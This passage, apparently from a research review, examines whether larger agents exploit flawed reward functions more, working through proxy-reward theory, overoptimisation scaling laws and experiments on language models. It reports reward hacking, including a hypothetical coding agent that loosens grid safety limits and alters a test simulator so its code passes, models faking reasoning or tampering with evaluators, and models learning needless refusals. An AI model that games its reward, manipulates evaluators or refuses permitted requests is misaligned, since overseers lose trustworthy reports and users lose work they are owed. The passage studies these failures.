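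To see why a condition on the full set of policies is so hard to meet, suppose an agent can go to one of three places. Their true rewards are 0, 4 and 10, and their proxy rewards are 0, 6 and 10. Both rewards rank the places in the same order, so an agent that has to pick one place can't raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the worst place and the best, its expected reward is 5 on both measures. If it then switches to always going to the middle place, its proxy reward rises from 5 to 6 and its true reward falls from 5 to 4.

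To prevent this, the proxy would have to assign the middle place a value of exactly 4, or more generally a value 40% of the way from the worst to the best. Skalse and colleagues show that the same problem arises in any environment with finitely many states and actions. They also tried excluding policies that have low proxy returns or behave very randomly, but neither helps because the remaining policies can still vary slightly in every direction.

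When the number of policies is finite, however, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two policies behave differently. Skalse and colleagues studied a small environment with two states and two actions. An agent that never randomises has four possible policies there, which can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Only 12 of those rankings correspond to a reward. For each of the 12, a designer can safely ignore the difference between some pairs of policies but not others, and any proxy that rates three policies equally must rate all four the same.

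An unhackable proxy may offer very little protection if it is unhackable only relative to a small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* shows that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. This rules out harm from switching between those two but guarantees nothing about any other policy.

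The policies a small network can represent fall between a finite list and the full set. In an environment with 10 states and 3 actions, a policy has 20 free numbers, two for each state, because the three action probabilities must sum to 1. A network with 5 parameters can't adjust all 20 independently, so it can represent only a small subset of the possible policies, and the impossibility result doesn't cover such subsets. The result does apply once a network has enough parameters to adjust all 20 freely. In principle, then, a proxy could be safe for a small network and hackable for a large one.

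This is weaker support for the effect of size than it may seem. Escaping the impossibility result doesn't make a given proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues describe two thin, infinite sets of policies, and only one allows a safe simplification of the reward. Realistic environments also have so many states that no practical network comes close to the threshold. Riverraid has an astronomical number of possible screens, and a network with ten million parameters is about as far from adjusting its behaviour on each one independently as a network with ten thousand. The impossibility result therefore doesn't distinguish between the small and large networks in the 2022 experiments. Only the simpler point applies, that extra policies can create opportunities for hacking but not remove them.

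Laidlaw and colleagues object that the definition of an unhackable proxy is "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues, who proposed it, largely agree. The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is that it undervalues some complicated behaviour that an agent is unlikely to come across by accident. For example, they say, an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change along the way.

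Skalse and colleagues are more worried about simple behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. An agent may learn these early on, which leads the designer to trust the proxy, and further optimisation then replaces them with something worse. The merging task has this structure, with the ordinary merge as the simple behaviour. But they say that only experiments can show how often hacking happens.

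### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the strongest conclusion. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, because a safe reward would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants.

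Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first is a humanoid running on an untrained network with random parameters. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is extremely capable and maximises a random reward. It will do everything in its power to bring about some arbitrary state of affairs, which may look nothing like the world as we know it. They set a safety threshold somewhere between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic. On this account, the danger comes from competence rather than random behaviour.

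Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The number of outages falls while the risk of a major blackout grows. The designer could forbid this trick once someone had thought of it, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

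Their main theorem puts a minimum on the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent can bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. D is a KL divergence that measures how much better the designer needs the result to be than it would be under a blindly chosen reward. If a blindly chosen reward almost never leads to a safe outcome, D is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome.

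Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case, in which every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and the designer wants the agent to end up with a safe outcome 90% of the time. Policies picked at random already do slightly better than this, at 95%. Each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and the designer has to write the reward before knowing which ones are. Then

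D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits

If the designer identified only one safe outcome, the agent almost certainly couldn't attain it and would instead pursue whichever attainable outcome the proxy happened to rank highest. To work out how much more the designer must specify, Marklund and colleagues randomly sort the outcomes into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. In about 90% of the groups, the outcome the proxy ranks highest has to be safe. This requires an average of at least 5.5 bits per group, or at least 5,500 bits in total.

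The 5,500 bits in this example are less than a kilobyte, so the theorem is alarming only if the numbers are much larger. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions.

This estimate may be too high, because the theorem counts the bits needed to find a safe outcome, and describing an outcome in full may take far more. If 1% of outcomes are safe, it takes under 7 bits to identify the safe ones, however long each outcome's description is. Terabytes are realistic only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. That could be true if every possible string of data counts as an outcome, since nearly all of them are gibberish, but a designer could rule out most of those with a few simple rules.

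The theorem excludes such rules by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that differs only by one line in a log file. With real preferences, the value of one outcome does give information about similar outcomes, and reward models rely on this to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave a full treatment to future work.

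They give a partial answer for the case where outcomes fall into known clusters, with the same true reward throughout each cluster and independent rewards across clusters. The same bound then holds, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach a cluster instead of a single outcome. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in each cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, p doesn't change, so generalisation doesn't reduce the bound.

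The minimum depends heavily on that last condition. Suppose instead that each cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cluster is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the other numbers from the toy case, the minimum falls from 5,500 bits to fewer than 9. A safe reward might still need more than 9 bits, because the theorem gives only a minimum, but the theorem no longer gives much reason to think a safe reward is out of reach.

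Independence and fully independent attainability within clusters are extreme assumptions in opposite directions. Similar outcomes probably tend to be attainable together, but not always. The theorem's strength as a warning about real systems therefore depends on how far human preferences generalise from familiar outcomes to the strange ones a very capable agent might bring about, which the theorem can't establish.

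### Why some capability still helps

If perfect optimisation of a flawed reward is catastrophic and random behaviour is merely useless, something in between might be best. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that starts from the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment or the reward, and give it an adjustable amount of optimisation pressure, λ. The agent maximises

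λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies)

At λ = 0 the agent picks at random from the starting policies. As λ grows, it gives the proxy more weight and moves further from those policies. The theorem is that if the starting policies aren't all equally good in practice, then however few bits of information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ will make the agent do better than the starting policies.

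Suppose two starting policies are worth 0 and 1 to the designer, so choosing between them at random is worth 0.5 on average. If the proxy scores the better policy 0.2 higher, then at λ = 2 the agent picks it with probability e⁰·⁴ / (1 + e⁰·⁴), or about 60%, and the expected true reward rises to 0.6. The proof uses a proxy that adds a lot of random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. When the pressure is low, the noise cancels out on average, and the scaled-down copy shifts the agent slightly toward better policies.

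This fits the pattern in which the true reward first rises and then falls, and it is a reason to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early. But the theorem covers only the start of the curve. It guarantees that some small amount of optimisation improves the true reward, but doesn't show by how much or when the improvement ends. The information bound covers the other extreme, an agent that knows the environment and finds the best possible policy. Neither result shows where a network with a million or a trillion parameters would fall between them, so an agent could become a thousand times more capable and still be on the rising part of the curve.

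The Goldilocks theorem also uses a proxy chosen to make the result work. A designer's actual proxy might have systematic errors instead of random noise, and then even slight optimisation could do harm.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

For large language models, Wang and colleagues offer a similar, informal explanation called the proxy compression hypothesis. People judge an answer by many features, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety, but training combines these into a single score, so very different answers can score the same. For instance, a checker that evaluates only the final answer may give a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one the same score.

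Wang and colleagues argue that three problems follow from this compression or make it worse. First, the score has blind spots, where quality drops but the reward stays high. Second, training pushes the model towards those blind spots, because it is easier to get a high score there than by doing the task properly. Third, when developers retrain the evaluator alongside the model, the two may adapt to each other in ways that preserve the blind spots. As models become more capable, they move from padding their answers to faking their reasoning, and eventually to manipulating the evaluator or tampering with the tests.

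This is a conjecture. No theorem supports it, and no single experiment tests all of it. Wang and colleagues introduce it to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, so they assume the trend that is in dispute. Evidence that a model exploits a blind spot supports the first part of the hypothesis but doesn't show that a weaker model would have exploited it less.

Some recent experiments support a link between capability and reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that language models began to hack their reward visibly only above a certain size, and only once direct probing showed that they had some understanding of how the evaluator worked. One would expect such a threshold if exploiting a flaw takes some skill. Instruction tuning also mattered. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the versions trained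 to follow instructions scored higher on the measure of this understanding than the untuned versions, with Llama 3 rising from 0.65 to 0.82. Safety training also seemed to keep some of the tuned models from acting on that understanding.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of small grid worlds designed to test AI safety. Training directly on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but it failed to improve a hidden measure of safety and sometimes made safety worse. The paper concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. The results support the claim about optimising proxies better than the claim about capability, because showing that capability matters also requires a comparison with less capable models.

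The weakest step in the compression hypothesis is the claim that cheating is easier than doing the task properly. That is true of a model that can't do the task, but a more capable model may find the honest solution easy as well. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long tasks, nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests. If greater capability makes honest work easier by more than it makes cheating easier, the same flawed reward could do less harm as models improve.

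## The case that the reward model matters and the agent's size hardly does

The arguments above are about larger agents trained on the same flawed reward. When the reward comes from a reward model, engineers can improve that model too. Gao and colleagues varied both the agent's size and the reward model, and found that the reward model mattered far more.

### A large reward model as the judge

To save the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and used 90,000 of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

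The agents were GPT-3 language models that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on human-written examples of following instructions. The researchers optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm that Pan and colleagues used for traffic and COVID, and using best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the policy unchanged.

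One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the top-rated answer out of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top-rated answer out of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34, so the larger search led to a worse answer. The top-rated answer out of 30,000, about potholes, had a gold score of 0.55. Because results for single prompts are this erratic, the researchers averaged over many.

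### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling this has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. They then used the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, as the measure of distance, and found that two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

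best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy has a score of 0. In both formulas, α represents the benefit of moving away from that policy, and β represents the damage that builds with distance. The researchers fitted the two coefficients separately for each method.

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and the score there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which it occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

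d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the score there is β × exp(α/β − 1).

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or picking the best of about 147 answers. The score falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to 0 at d = 4, where the chosen answer is no better than the first one the model would have written.

The reinforcement-learning formula shows why the reward model matters so much. Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for reward models of every size, and that β fell steadily as the reward model grew. Because β sits inside an exponential, a small improvement goes a long way:

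| Reinforcement learning with α = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the best attainable score by about a third and nearly triples the KL divergence at which the decline begins.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training, but the alternatives they tried predicted worse.

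More training data for the reward model also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If engineers cover the distance d in k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. In the example with β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two stages instead of one would raise the score from 1.36 to about 2.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran repeated rounds of this kind, and reward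 models with 160 million parameters consistently led to better gold scores than ones with 70 million.

### The test of policy size

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the agent's size by comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They optimised both against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and saw similar results.

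The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The researchers had expected it to overoptimise substantially faster, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which they treat as a sign of how far a policy has exploited the reward model, was also nearly the same for both.

Some invented scores show how these findings fit together. Suppose the small policy's gold score rises from 0 to 1.0 while its proxy score reaches 1.5, and the large policy's gold score rises from 0.4 to 1.2 while its proxy score reaches 1.7. The large policy gains less than the small one, 0.8 compared with 1.0, but still finishes ahead. The proxy overstates both final gold scores by the same amount, 0.5.

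The peaks in true reward line up when plotted against KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point rather than how long it has trained. In this experiment, the 6-billion-parameter policy moved less far than the smaller one in the same number of training steps, so the larger policy did not reach its peak sooner by moving faster.

The evidence is thin, though. Gao and colleagues point out that they tried only two policy sizes and may have missed a trend. Their reward models varied in size a thousandfold and their policies only fivefold, so an effect of reward model size would have been much easier to detect. Pan and colleagues' networks, by comparison, varied in size by a factor of at least 100.

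The gold model is another weak point because it has the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies and may make some of the same errors. If a larger policy were better at writing answers that both the proxy and the gold model overrate, its gold score would go up, and the experiment would record an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

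### Training as an update of the starting policy

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation for why size made so little difference. They draw on earlier work that treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference, in which one starts from prior probabilities and adjusts them in light of evidence. The starting policy supplies the prior, and the reward acts as the evidence. If an agent maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence, as in the Goldilocks theorem, the ideal result is

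new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(λ × proxy reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives a good answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10%, and the proxy scores the padded answer 1 point higher. With λ = 1, training raises the share of padded answers to 23%. If a larger model starts out padding only 5% of its answers, the same reward raises its share to about 13%. The formula does not include the number of parameters. A larger network matters only because it has learned a better prior from the human demonstrations, which would explain why it starts with a higher score but does not overoptimise faster.

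The experiment did not test this hypothesis directly. The formula describes the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty, but the main runs had no penalty. Gao and colleagues think it applies anyway because, in their setup, adding a penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. The formula also does not show whether a given network can find or represent that end point.

Even if the explanation is right, size can still matter in some cases. Before reinforcement learning, for example, a small model might have almost no chance of writing a fabricated proof convincing enough to fool the reward model, while a large one might do so once in ten thousand attempts. Training can then multiply that probability. A comparison of two models from 2022 on everyday instructions would be unlikely to reveal this effect.

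### Later tests with more policy sizes

Two later studies compared more sizes. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of 9 billion, about 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters against a fixed reward model, focusing mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The larger policies again gained less from training. Larger reward models helped modestly. Performance improved quickly early in training. Further data then kept raising the training reward but improved test results only slightly.

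This confirms part of Gao and colleagues' result over a much wider range of sizes. The larger policies gained less, but this could be because they had less left to learn or because they exploited the reward model more. We would need to know where the true reward peaked to tell which.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tracked that peak in creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and chose the better one. These judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies from 0.6 to 8 billion. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

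Much of the study supports the view that the reward model matters. With judges that gave only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote better stories when the judge was larger, even among judges already bigger than the policy. The results for policy size fit less well with the claim that it hardly matters. With judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but started to decline earliest, at about step 130, versus about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

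That result is closer to what Gao and colleagues expected than to what they found. The two results could still be compatible, because Raychev and colleagues' figures count training steps rather than KL divergence. If the larger policy moved further with each step, both policies could have peaked at a similar KL divergence. An engineer deciding when to stop a run would still have needed to watch the larger policy more closely. But it also produced the best stories at its peak, so its earlier decline did not make it the worse choice overall.

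Raychev and colleagues also found that the most accurate judge was not always the best one to train against. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training against judges that gave only a verdict produced better policies. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the gold rating peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge, on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. With the reasoning judge, the rating had fallen to 501 by step 460.

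The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the result casts doubt on a finding by Gao and colleagues, who had weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size or training data. If a more accurate judge can hold up worse, then error on held-out comparisons doesn't reliably identify the better reward model, and the advice to use a better one is harder to follow.

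### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Why the gold score falls at all bears on whether the agent's size should matter. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal:

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
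| Extremal | Optimisation leads to unfamiliar conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds | Relying on a wind gauge in winds too strong for it to measure |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy without changing what made it a good sign | A teacher altering students' grades |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals takes advantage of the proxy | People breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

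Regressional Goodhart can't be avoided with an imperfect proxy, but it is comparatively mild. In the earlier example with bell-curve noise, half of each gain in proxy score was real. In general, the real share is

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. This share is always positive, so on average the true score never goes down. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much the same in their experiments.

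A numerical version of the earlier example, in which a reward model favours long answers, shows how extremal Goodhart differs. Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true score of x(4 − x), which is highest at 200 words. If all the answers in the training data are under 100 words, a reward model might learn the straight line 3x, which stays within 0.25 of the true score in that range. At 200 words the proxy score is 6 and the true score is 4. At 300 words the proxy score is 9 and the true score is 3, and at 400 words the proxy score is 12 and the true score is 0. The true score has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with α = 4 and β = 1.

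Gao and colleagues blame the fall in gold score mainly on extremal Goodhart, which they take β to represent, and they take α to reflect regressional Goodhart. On this reading, β falls as reward models get larger because larger ones stay accurate further from their training data. This would also explain why policy size might not matter. In the example, answers go wrong beyond 200 words because of the reward model's training data, and small and large policies can both write 400 words.

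The claim that only extremal Goodhart makes the true reward fall can fail when the noise includes rare, very large errors. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy normally equals the quality, but for one answer in 1,000, picked at random, a glitch adds 100 points. Of the top 1% of answers by proxy score, nine in ten are excellent and one in ten is a glitch, so their average quality is about 2.4. The top 0.1% are all glitches, so their average quality is 0, the same as with no selection. As selection tightens, the true score rises and then falls, even though the errors are unrelated to quality.

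*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. When errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward rise without limit. But when extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the starting policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about selection. Optimizing the proxy too hard is at worst close to useless when errors follow a bell curve, but harmful when their tails are heavy enough. The paper estimates that safely selecting the top 1% by a proxy could require a correlation of 0.99995 between the proxy and the goal in the heavy-tailed case.

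Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This makes rare, extreme errors a less likely cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, though Gao and colleagues used different reward models. Systematic errors, like the one about length, remain a possible cause, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of quality.

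*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form of Goodhart's law to interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the data, and the extremal form to extrapolation, which estimates values beyond it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

The claim that the agent's size hardly matters is weakest for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this, because their models weren't capable of it. They warn that more capable models may be, and that their scaling laws could then break down. Comparing two policies that both lack this ability gives little evidence about a policy that has it.

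### What more preference data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the reward model's training data a more exact role. They consider a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy that can move at most a KL divergence of K from its starting point. Leaving out constants, the largest improvement in true reward grows as

√(min{ln M, K})

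The improvement depends on the smaller of two quantities: the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the KL budget, which limits how far the policy can move. Increasing only the larger one therefore achieves nothing. In practice, optimising well beyond what the data support can also lower the true reward, because real proxies are imperfect.

The square root of a logarithm comes from choosing the best of many random draws. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. In Aouad and colleagues' model, answers have independent true rewards, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The data give no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2M. The limit from K arises similarly,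 because picking the best of n answers requires a KL divergence of about ln n.

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises ln M from 6.9 to 13.8. If the KL budget is large enough, the attainable gain rises from √6.9 ≈ 2.6 to √13.8 ≈ 3.7 in the same units, an increase of 41% for a thousand times as much data. If the budget stays at 6.9, the extra data bring no improvement. Using a KL budget of 13.8 with best-of-n sampling would require about 2.7 million answers to every prompt.

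That 41% is a rough estimate. The theory's upper and lower limits on the gain differ by a factor of about √2, as large as the predicted improvement, so the estimate relies on experiments for the shape of the curve. Those experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the figure for a million is an extrapolation. The fitted curves also include a constant term, which changes the percentage. In Gao and colleagues' setup, a reward model trained on a thousand comparisons did barely better than chance.

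To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, plain ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The data clearly show that returns diminish steeply, but they barely distinguish the square root of the logarithm from the logarithm. When the researchers added realistic noise to the labels, plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than its square root did.

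None of this tests the effect of the agent's size, because Aouad and colleagues varied the proxies but took every answer from the same 4-billion-parameter model. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting that model's answers and left actual policy training to future work.

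## The case that larger models exploit flawed rewards less

A larger language model usually starts out better at the task, which may make cheating less common after training. Suppose a coding task gives 1 point to any program that passes the tests, whether it solves the problem or tricks the tests. On a typical problem, a small model has a 5% chance of writing an honest solution and a 5% chance of writing a trick. A large model has a 40% chance of an honest solution and the same 5% chance of a trick. Under the update formula from the previous section, training multiplies both chances by the same factor because both programs score 1. Once failures have almost disappeared, the small model cheats half the time, and the large model cheats about 11% of the time (5 in 45).

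This argument holds only if the honest solution scores as well as the trick. If the trick scored even slightly higher, enough training would favour it in models of any size. The large model must also gain less skill at cheating than at honest work. If its chance of writing a trick were 50%, it would end up cheating 56% of the time.

### Three measures that can disagree

"Exploits less" can mean different things, and studies of model size don't all report the same one. The true reward reached is how good the trained model's outputs are. The rate of exploitation is the share of outputs, or of newly earned credit, that takes advantage of a flaw. The gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, both on the same scale. An invented example shows how they can come apart:

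| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| True reward reached | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rate of exploitation | 40% of answers | 10% of answers |
| Unearned proxy reward per exploiting answer | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Proxy reward | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Gap | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The larger model gets more true reward than the smaller one and exploits the flaw a quarter as often. The gap between its proxy reward and true reward is still wider, because each exploit adds more proxy reward.

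### Image questions, from 2 to 32 billion parameters

The clearest evidence for this view comes from Yao and colleagues, who trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL model to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They first trained each model on example answers and used the result as its baseline. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning with one of several flawed rewards.

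The weaker reward was based on whether the model refused, not on whether its answers were correct. For a risky request, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. For a harmless request, answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5. A response counted as a refusal if a simple search found a phrase such as "I cannot". The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word.

The better reward still ignored the image, but it gave less weight to whether a response refused or answered and added points for overlap with a reference answer. A response that contained a fraction c of the reference answer's words earned 3√c points, so matching a quarter of the words earned 1.5.

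A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the results. The hacking rate is the share of responses it labelled as hacking, such as needless refusals or generic answers. The judge also scored each response, and the baseline's response to the same request, on a scale of 0 to 10. The "worse rate" is the share of requests on which the trained model scored lower than its baseline. Yao and colleagues call the average change in score the reward-oracle gap, but it compares quality before and after training, not proxy reward with true reward.

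These are the results on requests that were clearly harmless or clearly risky:

| Parameters | Hacking rate, weaker reward | Hacking rate, better reward | Worse rate, better reward | Average change in quality, better reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

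Under the weaker reward, the hacking rate fell by more than half, but nearly all of that drop came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The test set had 320 requests, so the difference between the two largest models is two or three responses. Under the better reward, the hacking rate fell with each increase in model size, while the change in quality showed no trend.

Larger models may have hacked the weaker reward less because they were better at telling risky requests from other requests. If a model thinks a request is risky with probability p, refusing earns an expected 9p − 3 more points than answering, so refusing scores better whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 234 of 649 requests were risky, or 36%. A model that couldn't tell which requests were risky would therefore score best by refusing everything, averaging about 0.12 points per request before the smaller adjustments,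 compared with about 2.04 for a model that could tell perfectly.

On these requests, the weaker reward favours needless refusals only when a model is unsure which requests are risky. A larger model is probably better at identifying the risky ones, in which case honest behaviour also earns it more proxy reward. Yao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the general argument that skill increases the reward from honest work.

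Even so, the weaker reward made the largest model worse. Its worse rate was 54.9%, and its average quality fell by 0.64 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.98 for the smallest model. The length penalty may be part of the reason. A ten-word answer to a harmless question earns 1.5 points, while a hundred-word answer earns 0.6, even if the longer one is far more useful. So a model can make the right decision about every request and still learn to give answers with too little detail.

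To find out whether training had created the failures, Yao and colleagues calculated the hacking rate among only the responses that earned more training reward than the baseline's. They call this the newly rewarded failure rate. It was higher than the overall hacking rate at 2 and 32 billion parameters, under both rewards. This shows that gains in reward went disproportionately to bad responses, even in the largest model.

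It is weaker evidence that the failures were new. Suppose the baseline refuses a harmless request in 40 words, the trained model refuses it in 10, and the shorter refusal earns 0.3 points more. The shorter refusal then counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the baseline made the same mistake. For the same reason, the hacking rate may fall with size partly because the larger baselines were already better.

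Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and much less for any other response, whatever the request. Models gained nothing by telling risky requests from harmless ones, so larger models should lose their advantage if the explanation above is right.

The hacking rate changed little with model size under two of the three training algorithms. It stayed between 48% and 53% under GRPO, which scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt. It stayed at 67% to 68% under RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, but quality fell further as the models grew: the worse rate on harmless requests rose from 79.5% at 2 billion parameters to 86.1% at 8 billion. But under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as the models grew. Better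 judgement about requests can't explain this drop. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models keep more variety in their answers under DAPO's limits on each update.

The training method could also explain the main trend. Yao and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on. The add-on had the same rank, a measure of its capacity, for every model, so it made up a smaller share of the larger ones. If training moved the larger models less from their baselines, they would have had less opportunity to hack the reward. The judge also belongs to the same family as the models, so it may score the larger ones higher because their writing is more like its own.

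### Answer length in training from preferences

An earlier result in favour of larger models comes from methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts.

The best known of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), runs the update formula backwards, working out an answer's reward from the change in its probability:

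reward = (1/λ) × ln(new probability / starting probability) + constant

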